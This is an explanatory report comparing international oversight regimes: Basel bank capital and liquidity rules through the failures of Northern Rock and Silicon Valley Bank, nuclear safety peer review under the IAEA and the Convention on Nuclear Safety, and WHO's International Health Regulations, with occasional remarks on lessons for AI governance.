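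Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how little a bank's capital ratio could reveal before the 2008 crisis. In June 2007 its supervisor let it use its own models under Basel II, the standard then coming into force. Mortgages looked very safe in those models, so the bank now had surplus capital, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its dividend. It relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, and in August that borrowing became very hard to get. In September its depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings.

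Northern Rock had followed the international standard, but the standard set no minimum for cash and other assets that a bank can sell quickly. Basel III added one, the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough of these assets to survive 30 days of stress.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, did not have to meet that liquidity requirement when it failed in March 2023. It had $209 billion of assets, but Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Fed added further exemptions in 2019. In an April 2023 review of its own mistakes, led by Barr, the Fed estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets required under the earlier rules. The committee could do nothing about the exemption because it lets members decide which banks count as internationally active.

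Full compliance might not have saved the bank, because the rule is based on 30 days of stress and the run was much faster. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

The bank's capital ratio was also misleading. At the end of 2022, it reported common equity of about 12% of risk-weighted assets, although rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. It had about $15 billion in unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity of $16 billion. Neither the US rules nor Basel III required it to subtract these losses from its capital. Basel III does count losses on bonds that a bank may sell before maturity, but the US had allowed banks of this size to ignore those too. Counting them would have reduced the bank's capital by only about $2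 billion.

Supervisors had seen many of the problems. The Fed's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and that Fed staff had been slow to force the bank's managers to act. RCAP could not have detected this slow response, because it compares rules and does not track what happens after supervisors find a problem.

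Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in the same month, and its case is more awkward for the committee. It was plainly an internationally active bank, and Switzerland applied the Basel standards to it. At the end of 2022 it reported common equity of 14.1% of risk-weighted assets and almost one and a half times the liquid assets that the 30-day rule required. Customers left anyway after years of scandals and losses, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS on 19 March.

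The March 2026 proposals would close part of the American gap. According to the Federal Reserve, banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion of assets would have to count gains and losses on bonds they may sell before maturity in their capital, with five years to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank's much larger losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity would still not reduce its reported capital.

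## Nuclear safety standards and peer review of national regulators

Unlike bank supervision, nuclear safety has a binding treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it provides for no inspectors or penalties. The IAEA does send inspectors into nuclear plants, but they look for signs of a weapons programme and have no authority to judge whether the plant is safe.

### Safeguards and safety

The IAEA has two separate jobs under its statute. It runs safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material meant for peaceful use does not end up in weapons, and it writes standards to protect people from radiation and accidents.

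Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. They declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors visit to measure it and check the agency's seals and cameras. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it must report the state to the UN Security Council. Such cases are rare, and *Diversion and non-compliance* (2022), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counts six.

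The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It had found Iran in non-compliance fifteen months earlier, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. In the meantime, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and Iran has not let the agency back into them. Russia and China opposed the resolution, and either can veto action by the Security Council. So even safeguards are hard to enforce against a government that refuses access and has powerful supporters.

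For safety, the IAEA's powers are much weaker.

| | Safeguards | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Prevent accidents and limit their effects |
| Who inspects plants | IAEA inspectors | The national regulator |
| What states must accept | Inspections, if they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | Questions from other states, if they joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety |
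| After a breach | A report to the Security Council | No formal penalty |

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" could refer to the agency's safeguards or its safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several adapt non-proliferation controls, with advanced chips in place of fissile material, and safeguards are a sensible precedent for that. But a body that checked how carefully companies test their AI models would be closer to the IAEA's safety work, where the agency has no general right to inspect anyone.

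### How voluntary standards become binding

Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes the three levels at which the IAEA publishes its safety standards. Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective and principles, Safety Requirements state what must be in place, and Safety Guides recommend ways to meet those requirements. For example, the Fundamentals include the independence of regulators as a general principle. The Requirements state that the regulator must be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear energy, and the Guides advise on how to organise and staff such a regulator.

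IAEA staff draft the standards, and five committees of national experts review them, each covering a subject such as reactor safety or transport. Member states comment on the drafts. A separate commission endorses every standard, but the Board of Governors must also approve the Fundamentals and Requirements.

States can ignore these standards, but many have made some of them binding, most simply by copying them into national law. States can also write safety principles into a treaty. According to the IAEA (2024), the obligations in the Convention on Nuclear Safety come largely from principles it published in 1993.

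EU members have less choice because a 2009 directive under Euratom, the EU's nuclear treaty, set binding rules on nuclear safety. The European Commission can take governments that break them to court. Malta has no nuclear power plants, but a Maltese law citing the directive requires the country's regulatory board to assess the national framework at least once every ten years and to invite an international peer review. Malta must therefore invite an IAEA review that is voluntary for most countries.

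The IAEA can also attach conditions to its help. Tokai University's *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that the standards bind a state in any operation the agency assists. A government that gets IAEA help with a research reactor must therefore meet the standards at that reactor, but not at its power stations. The condition has least effect on rich countries with large nuclear industries, because they seldom need the help.

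### A review cycle under the convention

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to license and inspect its nuclear power plants, give its regulator enough authority, staff and money, and separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) set out the steps of the review held every three years. The steps for the April 2026 meeting were as follows.

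1. By 1 September 2025, each party had to submit a national report on how it was meeting its obligations.
2. Other parties had until 15 December to post written questions in a restricted database.
3. The reporting country had until 16 March 2026 to answer them.
4. On 13 April the parties met in Vienna and divided into seven country groups. Each group mixed countries with large and small nuclear programmes and countries with none.
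5. Each country presented its report to its group and took more questions. The group then agreed on a review of that country, which recorded good practices, challenges and suggestions.
6. The full meeting adopted a public summary by consensus. At the next meeting, each country should explain what it has done about its challenges and suggestions.

France received more than 240 written questions, according to its regulator's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (ASNR, 2026). The regulator and the French nuclear operators wrote the answers together, and an executive from the power company EDF spoke at the presentation. France's review group praised its plan for finding enough skilled workers. It also identified two issues to watch: the number of construction applications the regulator must handle at once and the prospect of running old reactors beyond 60 years.

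This is a serious technical discussion, but the public sees little of it because the convention makes the debates confidential. The parties also can't do much about a country that gives bad answers. The treaty text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*, describes the convention as an "incentive Convention". If two parties disagree about what it requires, they must consult each other at a meeting. A country that cannot upgrade an unsafe old plant should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may take its energy needs and the economic impact into account.

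According to KSU, the Swedish training company, the drafters left out penalties because they wanted every country to keep improving, whatever its starting point. They feared that with penalties, governments would concentrate on formally meeting a minimum and see no need to discuss anything beyond it. Confidentiality may also help, since a regulator is more likely to admit a weakness if the admission will not be made public.

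It is hard to tell whether this works. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that most parties that answered its survey considered the convention useful. They particularly valued the duties to maintain a strong, independent regulator and to write the national report. But these governments were assessing a process they had designed and run themselves, a year before the Fukushima accident.

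### The 2026 review meeting

The convention had 98 parties by the April 2026 meeting, and 87 attended, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen parties sent no national report, although the treaty requires one. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so their reports would probably have added less safety information than those of countries with plants.

Some of the other lapses are more worrying. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, submitted its report late. Mexico, which operates two reactors, was one of 33 parties that asked no written questions. Bangladesh was building its first nuclear power plant, yet it was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received. Other countries can draw their own conclusions, but the convention gives them no way to make Bangladesh answer.

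Most countries took part properly. The parties asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to 96% of them on time. The country groups identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. The 79 parties that gave presentations received an average of about two challenges and less than one suggestion each. The groups applied different standards when giving praise, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent, so these counts cannot be used to rank countries.

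The parties also agreed that they need to discuss which reactors the convention should cover. It covers only plants on land, which excludes the floating plant that Russia already operates in the Arctic. Any discussion will take place during the next review cycle, which ends with a meeting in April 2029.

### The 2007 mission to Japan

A government that wants a closer examination of its regulator can invite a mission from the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA started in 2006. The IAEA's report *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) shows how a mission works and how much it can miss.

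Japan first assessed itself against the IAEA's standards. A small team visited in February 2007 to review the results and choose the main issues. In June, ten senior regulators from nine countries, supported by IAEA staff, spent six days in Japan. They interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. They then issued recommendations, milder suggestions and a list of good practices.

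The report describes an IRRS mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. It warns readers not to compare countries by the number of findings. IRRS missions deliberately avoid the kind of score that ICAO gives aviation authorities, which makes their results much harder for an investor, a journalist or a foreign government to use.

The most important question in Japan was whether the regulator was independent. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was attached to the energy agency within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. The reviewers nevertheless found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA's standard required, and noted that Japanese law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power.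 They only suggested that the law could state NISA's independence more clearly.

The reviewers were firmer about the overlap between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body that wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work. They recommended that Japan clarify which body did what. They also wanted NISA to pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents, and to keep its relations with the industry "frank and open yet formal". They listed NISA's thorough investigation of major events at nuclear plants among the good practices.

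Japan left NISA inside the ministry and kept the Nuclear Safety Commission. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped a later IAEA team, said the 2007 mission had also raised problems with the inspection system, but Japan had never acted on them (Phys.org, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016).

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant was designed for, flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not raised its defences, and the regulator, NISA, had not required it to. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament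 called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

The 2007 mission's job included judging whether NISA could resist pressure from the industry, though not checking the height of sea walls. Its judgment of NISA was badly wrong, possibly for several reasons. The mission lasted only six days, and the team relied heavily on documents and briefings from the officials it was reviewing. The reviewers also ran regulators that would host missions themselves, which gave them a reason to be polite. The team leader, André-Claude Lacoste, headed the French authority, which had received the first full mission a year earlier, though there is no sign that he was lenient toward Japan in return.

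A harsher report might not have prevented the accident, since Japan ignored the advice on inspections and could have ignored advice on independence too. But it would at least have given Japanese critics of NISA the IAEA's support. The actual review was favourable, and the government could cite it.

### Changes after Fukushima

In September 2012 Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. The change dealt with the main weaknesses in the old structure, but Japan made it only after the Fukushima disaster, and the 2007 mission had asked for only part of it.

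A new IRRS team spent 12 days in Japan in January 2016. *Japan's Regulator Needs To Prepare For Restarts, Says IAEA* (Dalton, 2016) reports that the team found the new authority had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as Japan prepared to restart reactors. The team also told Japan to improve its inspections. In a 2020 follow-up, the IAEA concluded that Japan had strengthened them, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. Japan had taken 13 years to fix a problem that peer reviewers identified in 2007. The second review was more effective, probably because the new authority needed to win back public trust and had more reason to take the advice.

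Fukushima had less effect on the treaty. Switzerland proposed amending the convention's article on design to require new plants to prevent large releases of radioactive material and old plants to move towards the same goal. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed the proposal. Three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify an amendment, which could have taken many years, and operators of old reactors may also have faced expensive upgrades.

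At a conference in February 2015, the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but creates no new legal duties. The EU had already written a comparable objective into its nuclear safety directive in 2014, along with joint reviews of a chosen technical subject at least every six years. EU governments, which already shared a court and a legislature, were willing to accept a binding commitment that the wider group would not. In 2026 the parties reaffirmed the declaration. According to the IAEA summary, national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with it, though this is mostly the countries' own assessment.

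### Peer review by the industry

Nuclear operators also review one another, and in the United States these reviews carry more force than the government reviews. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that a serious accident at any company's plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

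INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to evaluate each plant about every two years. It reports a confidential rating to the company's chief executive. Company heads also learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of people whose opinion matters to them. The ratings also affect what a company pays to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its other members would share the cost of a major accident, so they have a financial reason to care about a badly run plant.

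But peer pressure has worked best when backed by a government regulator. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the problems fixed. After the shutdown, it sent the board of the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. The board had much more reason to listen to INPO once the NRC had closed the plant.

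Operators founded a worldwide version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after Chernobyl. It also keeps its plant reviews confidential. WANO has a harder job because its members include state-owned companies in very different political systems and have no single insurer in common. TEPCO was a member, but before Fukushima WANO concentrated on how companies operated their plants and paid little attention to design, so its reviewers were unlikely to question the sea wall. Members later agreed to more frequent reviews that also cover design and preparation for severe accidents.

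Countries new to nuclear power are another difficulty. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), an industry guideline, says that plant managers had no practical guidance on how to prepare for pre-startup safety reviews or follow them up. This matters for countries such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, which are building their first nuclear plants and where neither the operator nor the regulator has much experience.

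Secrecy is the main weakness of industry review. Engineers will probably tell a visiting colleague things they would not tell an official, but outsiders cannot check whether the company acted on the advice. Members of an industry can also share the same blind spots.

### The independence of the US regulator

The NRC and INPO both helped write the US national report for the 2026 meeting, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The commission has long been a model for regulators elsewhere. It has up to five members with fixed terms, and Congress separated it from the government's promotion of nuclear energy in the 1970s.

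Since 2025, President Trump has brought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under closer control. An executive order in February 2025 required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant rules to the White House for review. In May, another order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order blamed the commission's caution for the small number of reactors built in recent decades. A separate order expanded the role of the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, in approving test reactors. In June, Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

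The case for faster licensing is reasonable, since a slow regulator can keep old coal plants running without making anyone safer. The NRC also remains outside the Department of Energy, which leaves it better placed than NISA was. But a commissioner who can lose the job at any time has less freedom to refuse a licence that the president wants. The danger is hard to see from outside, because the law may still describe the regulator as independent after its members have become more cautious about using their powers.

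The international system has few ways to respond. Other parties can ask the United States how it meets the convention's requirement to keep regulation and promotion separate, but their discussion is confidential. The public summary of the 2026 meeting mentions the importance of regulatory independence only in general terms and does not name the United States. The IAEA could examine the matter in an IRRS mission, but only if the US government invited one.

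### Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022, Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. All six of its reactors had stopped producing electricity by that September, but their fuel still needs cooling, which requires a reliable supply of power and water.

IAEA experts have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They can report on shelling, power cuts and staffing, and their presence may discourage some attacks. The agency has also helped to negotiate local ceasefires. In the autumn of 2025, for example, the plant lost its outside power and ran on diesel generators for about a month, until a local ceasefire let repair crews reach the lines. But the experts need Russian permission to move around the site, and they cannot order either army to stop fighting or Russia to hand the plant back.

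The convention assumes that each plant has one national regulator with the power to inspect it. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objects that Russia has prevented Ukraine's regulator from exercising effective control over the Zaporizhzhia plant and then tried to report on the plant as if it were Russian. The UK asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. The IAEA also regards the plant as Ukrainian, but it cannot restore the Ukrainian regulator's access.

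According to ASNR, the dispute took up much of the final negotiations in April 2026 because both Russia and Ukraine had to agree to the summary. The text they accepted records that an unnamed party could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia and cites a separate report containing their statements.

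## Health regulations and the duty to report outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a government may have one day to tell WHO about a dangerous outbreak, whereas parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety report every three years. But WHO cannot penalise a government for failing to report, and other governments often punish reporting by closing their borders to people from the affected country.

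A government can accept the regulations with a reservation, which limits how they apply to it, instead of opting out altogether. The United States accepted the 2005 version on condition that it could divide the duties between federal and state governments, because the states hold many of the country's public health powers.

### From the first cases to an international emergency

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026 shows how the procedure works. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment.

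National officials should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, using a decision tree in Annex 2 of the regulations. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require a report to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

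A country must report an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. By 16 May 2026 the DRC had 80 suspected Ebola deaths, and two travellers had carried the virus to Uganda's capital, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). Given the deaths and the spread to Uganda, the answers to the first and third questions were both yes.

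The government must then notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, through an office called the national focal point. The amended text published by the Council of the European Union also requires the government to report any health measures it has taken in response. A report can therefore arrive three days after officials first hear of an outbreak and still be on time.

WHO can also act on news stories, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports. It asks the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. On 31 December 2019, for example, WHO's staff in China found an online notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government about them on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the deadline. If a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share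 what it knows with other states.

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but neither can overrule him. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola outbreak such an emergency in mid-May.

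An emergency declaration allows WHO's Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. In August WHO issued separate recommendations for groups of countries facing different levels of risk, according to its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It updated its advice again in late November.

When the committee reported in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, but by 17 November the DRC had more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). WHO had warned in May that the outbreak was probably larger than the figures showed, and that fighting and informal clinics in the east of the DRC could make it hard to contain. The warning was sound, but the regulations could not provide the country with safe roads or working hospitals.

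### Restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice

When WHO declared the Ebola emergency, it advised other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. It argued that closures push people towards informal crossings, where health workers cannot monitor them, and recommended screening travellers as they left the affected areas. The United States introduced entry restrictions anyway, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026).

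Article 43 of the regulations lets a country go further than WHO recommends if the extra measures are based on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than a reasonable alternative that would give the same protection. If a country refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider. A country affected by the measures can ask for talks, but the country that imposed them faces no penalty for keeping them.

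Many governments have gone beyond WHO's advice. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017), a worldwide search for official travel restrictions, found that 58 countries, about three in ten parties to the IHR, had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had reported significant COVID-19 restrictions to WHO, and others had imposed them without reporting them.

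These figures are not a count of legal breaches, since Article 43 allows some extra measures. WHO's advice can also be wrong. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths until it had vaccinated most of its people, though being a remote island country helped.

### Omicron and the cost of reporting early

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Scientists there and in Botswana had spotted an unusual set of mutations within about two weeks of the earliest known sample. The South African scientists announced the finding publicly on 25 November, and Britain said that evening it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron the next day, and the EU and the United States announced restrictions within hours.

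Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had left the region before the bans began. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans were "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The bans also threatened further sequencing, because the cancelled flights normally brought in the chemicals that the country's laboratories needed for it.

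Governments that imposed bans could argue that even a short delay gave them time to offer more booster vaccinations. But by mid-December Omicron was spreading widely in Britain, which then removed all 11 African countries from its travel red list. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December.

A country can have a financial incentive not to report an outbreak, even when reporting is best for the world as a whole. To use invented figures, suppose an early report would save the country $100 million through outside help and faster treatment, and save the rest of the world $5 billion. If the report also leads to travel bans that cost the country $500 million in lost tourism, the country loses $400 million by reporting.

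This changes if someone else is likely to find the outbreak. If there is a 90% chance that a foreign laboratory will soon detect it and the same bans will follow, silence has only a 10% chance of avoiding the $500 million loss. Silence is then worth about $50 million on average, less than the $100 million the government would gain by reporting. WHO's power to use unofficial sources therefore gives governments a stronger reason to report, in addition to providing information. This power helps less in a country with few laboratories, little press freedom and few foreign visitors.

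Health and aviation create opposite incentives. The FAA restricts a country's airlines when that country's aviation authority supervises them badly, whereas South Africa lost access to foreign markets because its laboratories were good at detecting disease. Any scheme for reporting AI incidents could likewise penalize those who detect and report them.

### How WHO checks a country's capacity

The regulations also require each country to have the laboratories, trained staff and surveillance to detect and respond to outbreaks. The original deadline was 2012, but countries could ask for extensions. By late 2014, 64 countries had told WHO that they met the requirement, 81 had obtained more time and 48 had not said what they intended to do.

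Countries now face two main checks. Each country must assess itself once a year, using a questionnaire that has covered 35 indicators since 2021. It can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), the nearest thing in the IHR to an oversight audit. WHO introduced JEEs in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. For a JEE, the government first assesses itself, then discusses the evidence with a visiting team of foreign and international experts. The two sides agree on a score from one to five for each indicator, and WHO publishes the report.

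*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely countries' self-assessments agree with external evaluations. It compared 1,445 pairs of scores on matching indicators from 93 countries that had completed both in the same year between 2016 and 2023. After the scores were converted to a scale of 0 to 100, governments rated themselves 13 points higher on average than external evaluators did. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–17 to six in 2022–23.

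The researchers all work for WHO, which designed both tools, and they attribute much of the improvement to clearer and better-matched indicators. In the latest period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but there were only 22 evaluations, and a small sample makes real differences harder to detect. One of the three indicators that still differed covered the national focal point, the office that has to warn WHO. The study also cannot measure how honestly governments rate themselves if they never invite an external team.

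### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Researchers used COVID-19 to test the scores, along with those of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, a private ranking that uses public information and covers countries that have never had a JEE. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. The United States later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

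| Study | Countries | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues, 2020 | Up to 168 | Time to first case; reported deaths to July 2020 | Neither the JEE nor the GHS Index was a useful predictor |
| Jain and colleagues, 2022 | 91 | Reported deaths after 3, 6 and 12 months | Higher JEE scores went with more deaths at 3 months, with no clear link later |
| Bollyky and colleagues, 2022 | 177 | Estimated infections and the share of infected people who died | No meaningful link with preparedness scores |
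| Ledesma and colleagues, 2024 | Worldwide | Estimated infections and deaths in the first 300 days | Higher scores went with fewer infections and deaths |

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that the number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained most of the difference in how soon countries detected their first case of COVID-19. The preparedness scores added very little to that explanation. The share of people aged 65 or over predicted deaths much better than the scores did.

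*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) adjusted for age, access to health care and the strictness of government restrictions, and still found no sign that better scores on the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) meant fewer COVID-19 deaths. But each extra percentage point on the JEE was associated with about 3% fewer deaths from other communicable diseases in 2019. The researchers suggest that the evaluation suits small outbreaks of known diseases better than a pandemic caused by a new one. For example, it checks whether a country has a testing system but hardly considers whether that system could suddenly handle millions of samples.

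In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates of infections and deaths instead of official counts. They found that trust was more closely related to infection rates than any of the 12 measures of preparedness they tested. They calculated that global infections might have been 40% lower if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. That figure assumes that trust caused the lower infection rates, which a comparison between countries cannot establish.

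The strongest challenge to these findings is that many deaths were never recorded. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. At those rates, if two countries each had 1,000 deaths per million people, one would report 750 and the other 90, so the country with better surveillance would appear to have a death rate about eight times as high.

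They then compared JEE scores with death rates over the first 300 days. Based on reported deaths, a 10% higher score was associated with a 6% higher death rate. When they added estimated unreported deaths, it was associated with an 8% lower rate, and when they also adjusted for older populations, with a 15% lower rate. Only the last result was statistically significant.

This does not settle the dispute. Ledesma's team and Bollyky's both took their estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but reached different conclusions. Bollyky's team followed the pandemic for longer and adjusted for more national characteristics. The estimates depend heavily on modelling for the countries that counted the fewest deaths. One of Ledesma's co-authors works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the GHS Index.

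Whether countries with higher scores appear to have had more or fewer deaths also depends on the end date a researcher chooses. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that, among major EU countries and Britain, a higher score went with more deaths per head early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) reply that WHO never meant the scores to predict outcomes. The self-assessments hold governments to their promises, and the JEE helps them find gaps and attract money to fill them. A country may need laboratories to control an epidemic and still fail if its leaders ignore the test results. Stoto and colleagues add that governments cannot hold one another accountable for good leadership or public trust, however much these matter.

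This is a fair defence of the JEE as a planning tool, but a weaker one of its use as an oversight audit. A neighbouring government wants to know whether the country can contain an outbreak, and the evidence so far gives it little reason to rely on a high score.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 created a higher alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies. In May 2026, WHO judged that the Ebola outbreak did not meet this test.

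Each country must now also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. In the text published by the Dutch government, a new Article 44 bis sets up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for laboratories and surveillance. A new Article 54 bis creates a committee of states that can advise and assist with implementation but cannot punish. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) thought the changes could gradually strengthen national capacities, but cautioned that it was too early to know.

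Members left Article 43 unchanged, so a country that reports early is as exposed to travel bans as South Africa was in 2021.

The United States, Italy and Israel rejected the amendments. A country that rejects them stays bound by the earlier version, so the regulations now differ slightly from one country to another. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had until 19 March 2026 to decide (WHO, 2024) because they had refused an earlier change that shortened the deadline.

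The American withdrawal from WHO is a bigger break. President Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, and his government now considers it complete. WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for that year. The legal dispute is therefore mainly about the dues the United States has not paid. If the withdrawal is invalid, the country still has to report outbreaks under the older version of the regulations, while if it is valid, its duties are uncertain at best.

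The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and in May 2025 the remaining members approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than originally planned. The country may also receive less information about outbreaks abroad, as HealthDay noted when Americans in the DRC were exposed to Ebola. Other countries could lose early warnings from American laboratories, although the US government can still choose to share information with them directly.

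### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 could give countries a better reason to share what they find. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's network in early 2007, after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It feared it could not afford the vaccine. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing pandemic influenza viruses and vaccines, but it does not cover other diseases.

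Under the new agreement, countries would also quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that share. The details depend on an annex that members have not finished, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without it.

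Much of the disagreement concerns genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to them. If a laboratory in Kinshasa published the sequence of a new virus and a company downloaded it anonymously to design a vaccine, nobody could hold the company to a promise to share the vaccine. Poorer countries therefore fear that they will supply the data and receive the vaccines last.

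There is also a good case for open access. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence. A registration system would not necessarily have delayed that work much, but a slow or restrictive one could have. A compromise might require users to register and sign a standard contract, which would take minutes if the terms were agreed in advance.

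WHO members missed their May 2026 deadline and extended the talks by up to a year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They met again in July and September without reaching consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September meeting as calm but slow, with delegates still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan works for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but WHO's statements also describe unresolved differences.

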